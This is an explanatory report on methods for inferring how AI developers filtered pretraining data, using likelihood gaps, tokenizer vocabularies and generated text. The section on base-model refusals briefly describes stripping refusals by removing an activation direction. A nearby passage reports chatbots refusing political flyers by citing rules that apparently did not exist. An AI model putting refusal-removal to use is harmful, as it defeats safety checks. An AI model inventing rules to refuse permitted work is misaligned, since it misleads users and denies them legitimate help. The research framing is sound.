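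According to llmmadness, a model with safety-filtered pretraining data gives a charged word only a fraction of the probability that a model trained on open data gives it. The study infers that the gap comes from the pretraining data. The failure of the uncensored models is consistent with this, since removing refusals doesn't restore text missing from the pretraining data. The study also remarks that adjusting word probabilities is how someone would covertly shape what a billion people read. That remark hints at intent, which measuring a word's probability can't establish.

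Readers on Hacker News found several weaknesses in the article. One commenter, mort96, said it had no control category and suggested using foods. If "sausage" and "cauliflower" also showed a gap, we shouldn't expect a gap of zero from an unfiltered model. In the example above, leaving out neutral words would give 3.7 nats instead of 2.8.

Another commenter, Majromax, objected to the idea that a word "deserves" some probability on grounds of fluency alone. The article's opening example is "The family faces immediate _____ without any legal recourse", and someone reading the whole sentence might well think of "deportation". These models predict each word from the ones before it, so at the blank they have processed only "The family faces immediate". "Financial" is then a good choice, as in "financial hardship".

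The example may not be typical of the other contexts, but the tester can easily avoid the problem by putting the clue first, as in "The judge rejected the family's asylum claim and ordered their immediate". They can also compute the log-likelihood of the whole sentence with each candidate word in place, so that the later words count too.

A third commenter, nodja, pointed out that the models had different training data. A model trained on little smut or hate speech won't produce it at the usual rate just because it has stopped refusing. This supports the study's claim that the gap starts in the data, but doesn't explain why the data differed.

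### Other explanations for the gap

The study's explanation competes with much the same alternatives as in the earlier worked example about virology vocabulary, and with post-training as well.

gpt-oss-20b is the clearest problem. OpenAI released the model only after post-training, so its word probabilities can't show what pretraining alone produced. Making such a model stop refusing would not restore the base model either, since post-training also changes a model's tone and vocabulary. The filter that OpenAI disclosed may well have contributed to the gap, but the measurement cannot show how much.

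The baseline model, Pythia, was trained on the Pile, which was itself filtered. EleutherAI selected the Pile's sources, ran a quality classifier over its web pages, and decided against including a collection of erotic fiction. Pythia's probabilities for sexual words therefore reflect a developer's choices too. A gap between Pythia and another model shows only that the two differ, and either could be the unusual one.

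Olmo 2 could help show how large a gap can get for ordinary reasons. Its training data is public, though its web pages had passed a strict quality filter. If the gap between Olmo 2 and Pythia on some category is 1.5 nats, an equal gap between a Qwen model and Pythia is poor evidence of a secret topic filter.

Mansour and Heckel trained equal-sized models on two public datasets, and the models differed by 0.53 nats per token on the same text. The models in the flinch study also differ in size, age and amount of training. A stronger model may give a charged word a lower probability because it correctly predicts that another word fits better.

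Synthetic text is another possible cause. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2, an older generation than the models in the study, describes using earlier Qwen models to generate pretraining data. Text written by an assistant probably contains few slurs and little sexual language. If half of a model's training data were synthetic and contained none of those words, they would be half as common overall. Assuming that probability follows frequency, this would produce a gap of ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. To produce the full 2.8 nats in the worked example, about 94% of the data would have to be synthetic. Dilution could therefore explain a small gap without any deletion, but it explains a large one less convincingly.

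As with the dataset tests, a larger sample would measure the gap more precisely without revealing its cause.

Google's technical report on Gemma 2 says the company filtered the pretraining data to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances", partly to make the pretrained model less likely to produce harmful content. That statement is better evidence of filtering than the gap. A large gap would be consistent with it but would add little about which words or pages Google removed.

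### Refusals in base models

A model that its developer labels "base" may still have learned some of an assistant's habits. In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful instructions to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of them, compared with 90% for the corresponding assistants. These figures are rough because the researchers identified refusals by stock openings such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry".

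One researcher suggested that a pretraining filter might explain Gemma 2's refusals, because if a developer removes harmful answers from the data, the remaining replies to harmful requests will mostly be refusals. The researcher withdrew this explanation after considering Llama 1, which refused about half of the instructions even though Meta had trained it on data from before ChatGPT. The researcher still thought that filtering, together with ChatGPT's replies leaking into web data, might explain why newer base models refuse more fluently.

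Others doubted that the newer models were base models. One suspected that their developers had given them some safety training before release. Alibaba's report on Qwen2 partly supports the doubt, since it describes adding "high-quality multi-task instruction data" to pretraining. The reply was that Qwen2 still learned by predicting the next token. Both sides can be right, since Qwen2 may have learned this way from text that included many examples of an assistant at work.

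Pythia is a useful check because its training data is public and predates ChatGPT. A version of Pythia-12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt simply labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". It refused 100% when the prompt also introduced a helpful and polite AI assistant, though many of these replies were confused claims not to understand. Refusals are a plausible continuation of a conversation with a polite assistant, and excuses such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" are common online.

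Changing the prompt moved Pythia's refusal rate by 87 percentage points, about twice the average difference between the base models and the assistants. An outsider who used different prompts for two models could easily mistake the effect of the prompts for a difference in the models' training data.

The same experiment also showed why an "uncensored" model is a poor substitute for an unfiltered one. People often make uncensored models by finding a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, then removing activity along it. This almost eliminated refusals in the Gemma and Qwen base models but not in Llama 1. The technique targets only one mechanism, and a model may avoid a subject for other reasons.

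Refusals by finished assistants are even harder to trace. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, by the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its content decisions, looked at how chatbots handle criticism of governments. Gemini 3 Pro declined to create a flyer for protests against the King of Thailand and mentioned the country's lèse-majesté laws. Other models cited rules that, as far as the board could tell, did not exist. A model's explanation of a refusal is therefore weak evidence about how its developer built it. Slashdot's *New Free Speech Concern*, summarising an Associated Press story, reports that the board could not determine the causes but suggested that models might have absorbed biases from their training data and that companies might have weighed legal risks.

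Testing the base and post-trained versions of the same model would help separate these causes. If the base model already gives low probabilities to criticism of a government, and post-training doesn't lower them further, the cause is probably in pretraining or midtraining. If the base model predicts such criticism normally, post-training is the more likely cause. The Qwen2.5 comparison described near the start showed that post-training had changed how the model handled political topics about China, but that doesn't rule out an earlier filter on those topics.

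### Comparing versions of the same page

A tester can avoid many of these problems by comparing two texts within one model, since the tokenizer, size and training are then the same for both. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) did this with Wikipedia. They collected versions of the 5,000 most popular topics from 2016 to 2023 and computed each model's average negative log-likelihood on them. A model trained mainly on the March 2020 versions should predict those best.

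van Adrichem and colleagues later extended the method to newer models. The table shows some of their results, along with estimates from a second method based on verb tenses.

| Model | Training data ends | Wikipedia versions predicted best | Year implied by verb tenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2020 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| Olmo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |
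| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |

For all five models trained on the Pile, including GPT-NeoX, the best-predicted versions date from six months before the end of the data. For the other eight models tested, they are three to five years old.

*Dated Data* traces such mismatches to two main causes: Common Crawl's archives contain many old copies of Wikipedia articles, and deduplication often fails to remove them. A deduplication program may miss an old version of an article if editors have since changed enough of the wording. The researchers also found many exact duplicates that the programs should have caught.

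The Pile was largely free of the problem because it contained relatively little Common Crawl text and its creators had deliberately repeated a recent Wikipedia dump. Deduplicating the Pile weakened the match because it removed the deliberate copies but missed accidental ones.

This is one of the better examples of learning about a filtering step from a model's behaviour. The likelihoods showed that something was wrong, and a search of the training data for duplicates explained it. *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) presents the work as an example of what open models make possible.

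Meta has not released the data for Llama 3.1, so nobody outside the company can search it in the same way. The model's preference for versions from 2019 resembles that of RedPajama, an open model, which suggests that Meta's pipeline also left many old copies in place. Meta might instead have repeated an old Wikipedia dump on purpose. The articles' text probably doesn't explain the preference, because the Pile models favoured a different date for the same articles.

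van Adrichem and colleagues treat the distance from the end of the training data as an error, averaging 2.71 years over 13 models. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out when a model's data ends. For somebody studying deduplication, the mismatch is the useful part.

### What verb tenses reveal about the training stages

The second method in the table compares the probabilities of single words within one model. The tester gives a base model openings such as "In 1960 there", with different years, and compares the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The first year for which the present and future forms are more likely is the estimate of the model's current year. The estimate was off by an average of 0.85 years over the same 13 models.

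The estimate can still be far off. Adding a month to the prompt should have made it more precise, but for Olmo 2 7B the change moved the estimate to January 2029, more than five years after the data ends.

The more important result for anyone studying filters is that the year implied by the models' verb tenses moved later during midtraining, from 2021 to 2023 for the smaller Olmo 2 model and from 2022 to 2024 for the larger one. The training data changed in the same way. Counting the verbs that follow "In [year] there" gave 2020 for the pretraining data and 2024 for the midtraining data.

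Midtraining uses far less text than the first stage, yet it shifted the estimate by two years. A developer could thoroughly filter the first stage and then hide much of the effect by adding enough text on the missing subject during midtraining. Or an outsider might find a gap that arose in midtraining and wrongly attribute it to filtering of the main web data.

Post-training had much less influence on the tenses. When researchers prompted the models to treat each of 351 target years as the current year, the models stated the new year 94.6% of the time, but their tenses matched it only 1.7% of the time. Fine-tuning on data with altered years moved the tenses to the target year in only one of eight models.

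Asking a model what year it is mostly reveals the effects of its post-training or its prompt, while the tenses it favours still reflect earlier training. Similarly, post-training could easily change an assistant's answer to "What do you know about virology?", but the way it predicts ordinary sentences about viruses could be harder to disguise. That makes indirect tests worth trying on models such as gpt-oss that have no public base version, although dates and hazardous knowledge may not behave alike.

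An outsider could also try to detect a particular filtering rule, such as the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist, which flags documents containing at least two of its terms. Text that passes this blocklist would contain each term alone but very rarely two together. Normally, one virology term in a sentence makes another more likely. In a model trained on the filtered text, this increase should be smaller than for similar pairs of botany terms. This test is only a suggestion, but researchers could try it on the Deep Ignorance models, which are public.

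### Controls for a convincing study

A study that used likelihood gaps to argue for a topic filter would need several controls:

- **Base models:** The tester should use base models, preferably including versions saved before midtraining, and check what the developer has disclosed about instructions and synthetic text in the data.
- **Neutral words:** The tester should choose these before seeing any results and match them to the charged words as described above. A category such as food would show how large a gap appears when no filter is likely.
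- **Human completions:** The tester should ask people to complete the same sentence openings. If 60 out of 100 choose the charged word, it clearly fits the sentence, and this judgement doesn't depend on any one training dataset.
- **Identical measurements:** The tester should use the same prompts for every model and compute the probability of whole words.
- **A known filter:** As a positive control, the tester should try the method on models that differ only in a known filter, such as the medical ones that Rathi and Radford trained.
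- **Several reference models:** The tester should include open models of similar size and age, so that the normal variation between unfiltered models becomes visible.

The number of reference models limits how strong the evidence can be. Suppose the target has a larger adjusted gap than any of five open models without topic filters. If the target also had no topic filter and was otherwise comparable, it would have a one-in-six chance of having the largest gap. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 19 reference models. These would need to come from different pipelines, since several sizes of Pythia trained on the same data are close to being a single reference.

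## Evidence from tokenizers and generated text

A likelihood comparison requires the tester to choose words or pages in advance. An outsider can instead let a base model write freely and look for signs of the training data in the output. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, also provides evidence, because developers build it from a sample of text before they train the model. Both kinds of evidence are more useful for inferring the overall make-up of a developer's data than for identifying the rule that removed a given page.

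### Recognising a dataset by its fingerprint

A data pipeline leaves regularities of format, wording and content in the text it keeps, which together form a dataset fingerprint. To test how distinctive these fingerprints are in public datasets, Mansour and Heckel fine-tuned a 160-million-parameter language model to classify pages by source dataset, then evaluated it on 8,192 new pages from each.

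C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb were all filtered from Common Crawl in similar ways, but the classifier still picked the right dataset 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With five datasets to choose from, it was right 60.7% of the time. Two machine learning researchers sorted new pages from C4 and FineWeb with 63% accuracy after studying samples of both, compared with about 87% for the classifier.

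To find out what the classifier relied on, Mansour and Heckel altered the C4 and FineWeb pages and retrained it. When another language model reworded the pages but kept their format, accuracy fell only to 83.2%. When they kept the original wording but removed line breaks, lists and other layout, it fell to 72.4%. A method that only counted words reached 63.5%.

Much of the fingerprint therefore comes from the layout, which depends more on the parser than on which pages a developer removed. Filtering also affects the content. The datasets built with a machine-learned quality filter contained much less advertising than C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb.

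These fingerprints persist in the text that trained models generate. The researchers took three base models, each trained on a single dataset (RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline or FineWeb-Edu), and generated texts from them, starting each text from a single token. A classifier trained only on the original datasets matched 89.15% of the generated texts to the correct dataset, compared with 89.76% of real pages from the same datasets.

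The conditions were favourable because the three datasets are easy to tell apart and the opening tokens followed the distribution of first tokens in each model's real training data, which an outsider would not have. More importantly, the classifier can only choose among the datasets it was trained on. Given text from a lab's secret dataset, it would still label the text as RefinedWeb or one of the other two. The label might show that the lab's data resembles RefinedWeb, but not that the lab had added a blocklist of pathogens.

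Mansour and Heckel also point out that the method struggles when two datasets contain the same kinds of text in different proportions. A topic filter produces this situation. Suppose virology makes up 0.5% of one dataset and a filter has removed it from an otherwise identical copy. The best possible classifier would recognise the virology pages and guess on everything else, so it would be right only 50.25% of the time.

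### Perplexity across datasets

Fingerprints also show up in perplexity. The table gives the perplexity of five of the small models that Mansour and Heckel trained, each on 3.2 billion tokens from one dataset. Lower values mean better predictions.

| Text to predict | Trained on C4 | FineWeb | RefinedWeb | DCLM-Baseline | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 30.5 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 41.2 | 43.5 |
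| FineWeb | 39.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 41.4 | 45.1 |
| RefinedWeb | 46.1 | 38.9 | 35.1 | 46.2 | 51.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 54.8 | 53.1 | 45.4 | 32.3 | 57.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 31.4 | 28.9 | 29.5 | 28.9 | 23.7 |

In every row, the model trained on that dataset predicts it best. But an outsider with one released model has only one column, and guessing that the model trained on the dataset it predicts best would be wrong for three of the five models. The models trained on FineWeb, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline all predict FineWeb-Edu best, probably because educational prose is easier to predict. The comparison works only with several similar models, a requirement that also limits likelihood gaps.

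A sixth model, trained on a mixture of the datasets, came close to the best result on every row. A lab's model trained on several blended sources would therefore show a much fainter pattern than these single-dataset models.

### Estimating a mixture from generated text

Generated text can give a rough idea of a model's training mixture. Mansour and Heckel used two 1.3-billion-parameter models whose training mixtures are public. One was trained on books, GitHub code, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, and the other on those four sources plus C4, scientific papers and Stack Exchange. They generated 2,048 texts from each model and counted how many a classifier assigned to each source.

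The estimates were close to the true proportions for most sources. The classifier's main error was assigning some Common Crawl text to C4, which is a filtered version of Common Crawl.

The researchers then gave the seven-source classifier text from the four-source model. It assigned almost none of the text to scientific papers or Stack Exchange, correctly indicating that the model had trained on neither. Few of the tests in earlier sections can show so directly that a source is absent. However, the classifier again assigned some text to C4, which this model had not trained on either. The method detected that distinctive sources were missing, but it confused two sources that differ mainly in their filtering, which is the kind of difference an outsider looking for a filter usually needs to detect.

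Post-training makes this kind of sampling much harder, because an assistant given a single token tends to reply with something like "Hello, how can I help you?" instead of a random web page. gpt-oss-20b has no public base version, so an outsider can't collect random text from it and count how often each subject appears.

Mansour and Heckel put ordinary questions to gpt-oss-20b and six other assistants. Their small classifier could tell most pairs of assistants apart by their answers, but it misclassified 48.7% of the answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which is nearly chance. They suspect that DeepSeek fine-tuned its model on GPT-4o's answers. An experiment supports this: after they fine-tuned a Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers, a stronger classifier's accuracy at separating the two models fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. This is useful evidence about post-training data, but it is weak evidence of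 which web pages a lab discarded years earlier.

### How a tokenizer reflects its training data

A tokenizer is easier to examine than a model. Even companies that keep a model's weights secret often publish its tokenizer so that customers can estimate their bills.

Most developers build tokenizers with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes (for English, effectively letters), joins the most common pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token, and repeats. Suppose the text contains "the" five times, "then" twice and "hen" four times.

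| Step | Most common pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 11 | he |
| 2 | t + he | 7 | the |
| 3 | he + n | 4 | hen |
| 4 | the + n | 2 | then |

If "hen" had appeared six times, the pair "he + n" would have occurred eight times at step 2, and "hen" would have become a token before "the". The merge order therefore contains information about the text, and it is stored in the tokenizer because splitting new text requires it.

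Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, worked backwards from the order to the proportions of different kinds of text. Suppose a tokenizer's data consisted of ordinary web pages and pages on poultry farming. In a sample of ordinary pages, "t + he" occurs 60 times per thousand words and "he + n" 10 times. In a sample of poultry pages, the figures are 50 and 90. If the tokenizer merged "t + he" first, then the share of poultry pages, p, must satisfy

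60(1 − p) + 50p ≥ 10(1 − p) + 90p

so p is at most 56%. Another merge gives a lower limit. Say the tokenizer formed "egg" before "law", and the samples contain "egg" once per thousand words in ordinary pages and 40 times in poultry pages, and "law" nine times and never. Then 1(1 − p) + 40p ≥ 9(1 − p), so p is at least 17%.

A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and each one gives an inequality for every pair the program could have chosen instead. The samples never match the original data exactly, so some inequalities will conflict. Hayase and colleagues use linear programming to find the proportions that violate the inequalities least.

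The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had trained themselves, with 100 random mixtures in each setting. For mixtures of 112 languages, the typical error was about 0.01 percentage points per language. For five broad sources (web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code), it was about 1.3 points, because English text from different sources shares most of its vocabulary. Mismatched samples also increased the error, from about 0.015 points to 1.7 when the tokenizers had been trained on web pages in ten languages but the samples came from Wikipedia.

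Some of their estimates for commercial tokenizers are below.

| Tokenizer first released with | Estimated training data |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.1% English, 15.4% books |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% code, 3.2% non-English text |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% non-English text, 7.4% books |
| Llama | 23.1% books, 11.3% web pages |
| Claude 1 | 57.5% code, 17.4% books |

The GPT-2 figure fits OpenAI's statement that it kept only English text, so the method can detect the effect of a language filter. The Llama figures look wrong as a description of the model's training data. Meta reported that 82% of that data came from Common Crawl and C4 and only 4.5% from books. Hayase and colleagues suggest that Meta built the tokenizer from a different mixture. Alternatively, their samples of web text may not have matched Meta's, which could make the method count web text as books. They estimated at least 7% books for every tokenizer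 they studied, including GPT-2's, whose developers had not deliberately added any.

An error of one or two percentage points would hide a filter that removed half a percent of the text, as in the virology example above.

### Testing whether a website is in a tokenizer's data

Rare tokens can reveal more specific sources. For example, OpenAI's tokenizers contain the token "davidjl", part of a Reddit username. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test of whether a whole website was in a tokenizer's training data. The test resembles dataset inference but uses the tokenizer's vocabulary instead of the model's likelihoods.

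1. The tester trains many comparison tokenizers on random collections of websites, with and without the site in question.
2. The tester discards tokens that appear in both groups of tokenizers and keeps the distinctive ones.
3. If the target's vocabulary shares more distinctive tokens with the tokenizers that included the site, the developer probably used the site.

The test was tried on 4,133 websites from C4, with target tokenizers trained on a random half of them. With 96 comparison tokenizers, the AUC rose from 0.693 for a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens to 0.771 for one of 200,000, the size of OpenAI's recent vocabulary. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test detected 34.6% of the sites used to build the 200,000-token vocabulary. Distribution shift doesn't explain these results, because a classifier that used only the sites' words could not tell the halves apart. A version of the test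 that compared merge order instead was no better than guessing.

Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain why some tokens can show whether a developer included a particular site. Suppose a string needs 1,000 occurrences to enter the vocabulary. A forum's nickname for its moderators appears 900 times elsewhere and 300 times on the forum, so it becomes a token only if the developer included the forum. A word with 50,000 occurrences becomes a token either way. Merge order depends mostly on the whole collection, so it reveals broad proportions but almost nothing about one site.

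Their test measures how much of a site's text is made up of rare tokens in the target tokenizer's vocabulary, then compares this with tokenizers trained without the site. With a 200,000-token vocabulary, it raised the AUC to 0.875 and needed no more than 20 comparison tokenizers. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected 36.8% of the sites in the target's training data, only slightly more than the earlier test, and with smaller vocabularies it detected fewer.

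These results are good for membership tests, although a whole website is easier to detect than a single page. Negative results are also more informative here. If a site had a 50% chance of being absent from the training data, a "not used" result raises that chance to roughly 80% with a cut-off that balances false positives and false negatives, but only to about 61% with a cut-off that gives 1% false positives.

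Jain and colleagues caution that the evidence so far comes only from C4 websites. The tester must also know how the developer trained the tokenizer and have similar text for the comparison tokenizers, so an unknown filter would again distort the comparison. A site missing from the tokenizer's data may still be in the model's training data, since developers often build tokenizers from a small sample.

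### Under-trained tokens

Differences between the tokenizer's training data and the model's can be evidence of filtering. If a string was common enough in the tokenizer's data to become a token but rarely appeared in the model's training data, the token will be under-trained. One explanation is that the developer removed text containing the string after training the tokenizer but before training the model.

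Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed ways to find such tokens. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token. In many models, training shrinks all weights slightly at each step, and a token's input embedding grows again only when the token appears. An embedding whose numbers are all close to zero therefore suggests that the token was rare in training. As a check, they prompt the model to repeat the token and count it as under-trained if its probability never reaches 1%.

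For one version of Olmo, whose training data is public, the measures tracked actual token counts across the full range, from tokens that never appeared to extremely common ones. An outsider with the weights can therefore estimate roughly how often each token appeared in a model's training data, which is close to what someone studying filters needs to know.

But filtering is only one possible cause, and reusing another model's tokenizer seems to be more common. Land and Bartolo confirmed 67 under-trained tokens in GPT-2 XL but 200 in GPT-J, an independent model that uses GPT-2's tokenizer. They found 10 in GPT-NeoX-20B and 178 in Olmo, which reuses GPT-NeoX-20B's tokenizer. Olmo's training data came from different sources, so this could happen without its developers removing anything.

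A token can also come from a single file. StarCoder2, a model for writing code, has several under-trained tokens made of run-together "lorem ipsum" placeholder text, which Land and Bartolo traced to one document about the maximum length of variable names in Java. Other under-trained tokens are left over from merging, in which a program joins shorter tokens into longer ones, such as "the" and "n" into "then". A fragment that only appeared inside a longer word stays in the vocabulary after the merge but is almost never used.

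The same traces in Google's Gemma models can support opposite conclusions. The models' vocabulary contains many words with the long s, a letter form that printers abandoned around 1800. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, found that such words dominate the strongest patterns in the output layer of Gemma 2 2B, and concluded that Google had trained the model on a large volume of old text. But Land and Bartolo found that many long-s tokens were under-trained in the first Gemma models. They also explain that the output embeddings of rarely seen tokens drift in a shared direction during training, which could produce the pattern Miyashita saw.

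If the long-s tokens are under-trained in Gemma 2 as well, Google may have removed badly scanned old books after building the tokenizer. However, Gemma's vocabulary is a subset of the one for Gemini, Google's larger model family, so the tokens may instead come from old books that were in Gemini's data but never in Gemma's.

### Spam in OpenAI's vocabulary

The most disputed case is o200k, the vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in May 2024. Chinese speakers soon noticed that many of its longer Chinese tokens were phrases from gambling and pornography sites. For *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a team of Chinese speakers label every token of more than two Chinese characters. The team classified 773 of these tokens, or 46.6%, as polluted. Gambling accounted for 27.7% of the long tokens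 and adult content for 13.2%. Most of the other polluted tokens related to online video or were odd phrases. The vocabulary of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had no polluted tokens of this length, compared with 1% for Alibaba's recent Qwen models.

The 46.6% is a share of vocabulary entries, not of the training text. Spam sites repeat fixed phrases many times, while ordinary writers vary their wording, so spam will be over-represented among long tokens even if it is a small part of the data.

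Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate the amount of text behind one token, the name of a Japanese adult performer.

1. They trained tokenizers on public datasets and measured how a token's frequency falls as its position in the vocabulary rises.
2. The performer's name is at position 185,946, which implied that it made up 0.000085% of GPT-4o's Chinese training text.
3. They collected pages containing the name from Common Crawl and measured how much of the text on them was the name itself. Dividing by this share gave an estimate that such pages made up 0.5% of the Chinese data.
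4. As a check, they mixed pages of this kind into the Pile at 0.5% and trained a new tokenizer. The name landed at position 181,497, close to the real one.

The general approach has some support from a test on the public dataset mC4, where it gave an estimate that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, compared with 2.14% by direct count. The estimate for the performer is much less certain. The third step implies that the name made up about one part in 5,900 of the text on the relevant pages. If OpenAI's copies of these pages repeated the name ten times as densely, the estimate would be 0.05%.

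The check also seems to test a different quantity. The Pile is mostly English, so adding the pages at 0.5% makes them 0.5% of the whole mixture, not of its Chinese text. Hayase and colleagues list the most common non-English languages in GPT-4o's tokenizer data, down to Hindi at 1.4%, and Chinese is not among them. If Chinese made up at most 1.4%, then 0.5% of the Chinese text would be at most 0.007% of the total, about 70 times less than in the check.

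The claim that the performer's name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite word for "hello" is also doubtful. The two tokens are close together in the vocabulary, at positions 185,946 and 188,633, so they should be about equally frequent. The formula weights tokens by length, and because the name has five characters and the greeting has two, the weighting alone would give a ratio of 2.5.

### Was the spam removed before training?

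None of this shows whether GPT-4o trained on the spam, but its behaviour suggests that these tokens were rarer in its training data than ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues asked it to explain and repeat long Chinese tokens. It correctly explained 88.0% of the normal tokens but only 43.7% of the polluted ones, and it repeated 96.0% of the normal tokens but only 54.2% of the polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, which splits the same phrases into smaller tokens, repeated all of them and explained 72.2% of the polluted ones. So the polluted phrases are somewhat harder to explain even when they are split up, but GPT-4o has an additional problem with the long tokens.

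Zhang and colleagues think the spam was common in pretraining but missing from later training, which weakened the model's grasp of it. They note that GPT-4o often responds to one spam token with another, as if it had learned that they occur together. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI built the tokenizer from uncleaned web text, removed most of the spam before training the model, and never looked closely at the vocabulary. In that case, the model's weak grasp of the spam tokens would be a visible effect of a pretraining filter.

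If OpenAI did remove the spam, it didn't remove every instance. GPT-4o explains nearly half of the polluted tokens correctly, and GPT-5 and gpt-oss can also translate some of them. A model receives a token as a single unit, without the characters inside it, so it can translate the token only if the token appeared in its training data. It could have learned the token from a spam site, or from one of the GitHub repositories that list phrases for moderators to block.

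A third possibility is that the tokenizer's sample contained a larger share of Chinese web pages than the model's data did. Such samples can be small; Zhang and colleagues report that DeepSeek built its V3 tokenizer from 24 GB of text. The three explanations predict different results from two tests.

| Explanation | A base model's handling of spam tokens | How often the model met spam tokens, compared with normal Chinese tokens at similar positions |
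|---|---|---|
| Spam stayed in pretraining but not in later training | Good | About as often |
| OpenAI removed most spam after building the tokenizer | Poor, with exceptions | Much less often |
| The tokenizer's sample had more Chinese web text | Poor, and weaker on normal Chinese tokens too | About as often |

GPT-4o's good results on normal Chinese tokens count against the third explanation. Choosing between the other two would be easiest with a base model, but OpenAI has not released one that uses this vocabulary. Outsiders could run the second test on gpt-oss, using Land and Bartolo's measures to estimate how often each token appeared in training. In the little evidence available so far, some spam tokens have unusually long embeddings in gpt-oss, while reserved tokens that never occur in text have very short ones. This makes it unlikely that the spam tokens never appeared in training.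 But an embedding's length also depends on the training settings, so it isn't a reliable measure of how often a token appeared without a comparison to similar normal tokens.

Even clear evidence that the spam was removed would not show which rule removed it. A topic filter against pornography and gambling could have done so, but so could a quality filter or deduplication, since spam sites copy the same phrases across thousands of nearly identical pages.

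A tokenizer can be older than the model that uses it, which further limits the inference. OpenAI reused o200k for GPT-5 and gpt-oss, which it released more than a year after GPT-4o. The junk tokens in gpt-oss are therefore evidence about text that OpenAI had collected by May 2024. If those tokens were rare in gpt-oss's training data, OpenAI may have filtered that data more strictly, or it may have collected different data, as the developers of GPT-J did when they borrowed GPT-2's tokenizer. For Llama 3, Hayase and colleagues found that Meta copied the first 100,000 merges from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer and added 27,744 of its own, so most of the vocabulary reflects another company's data.
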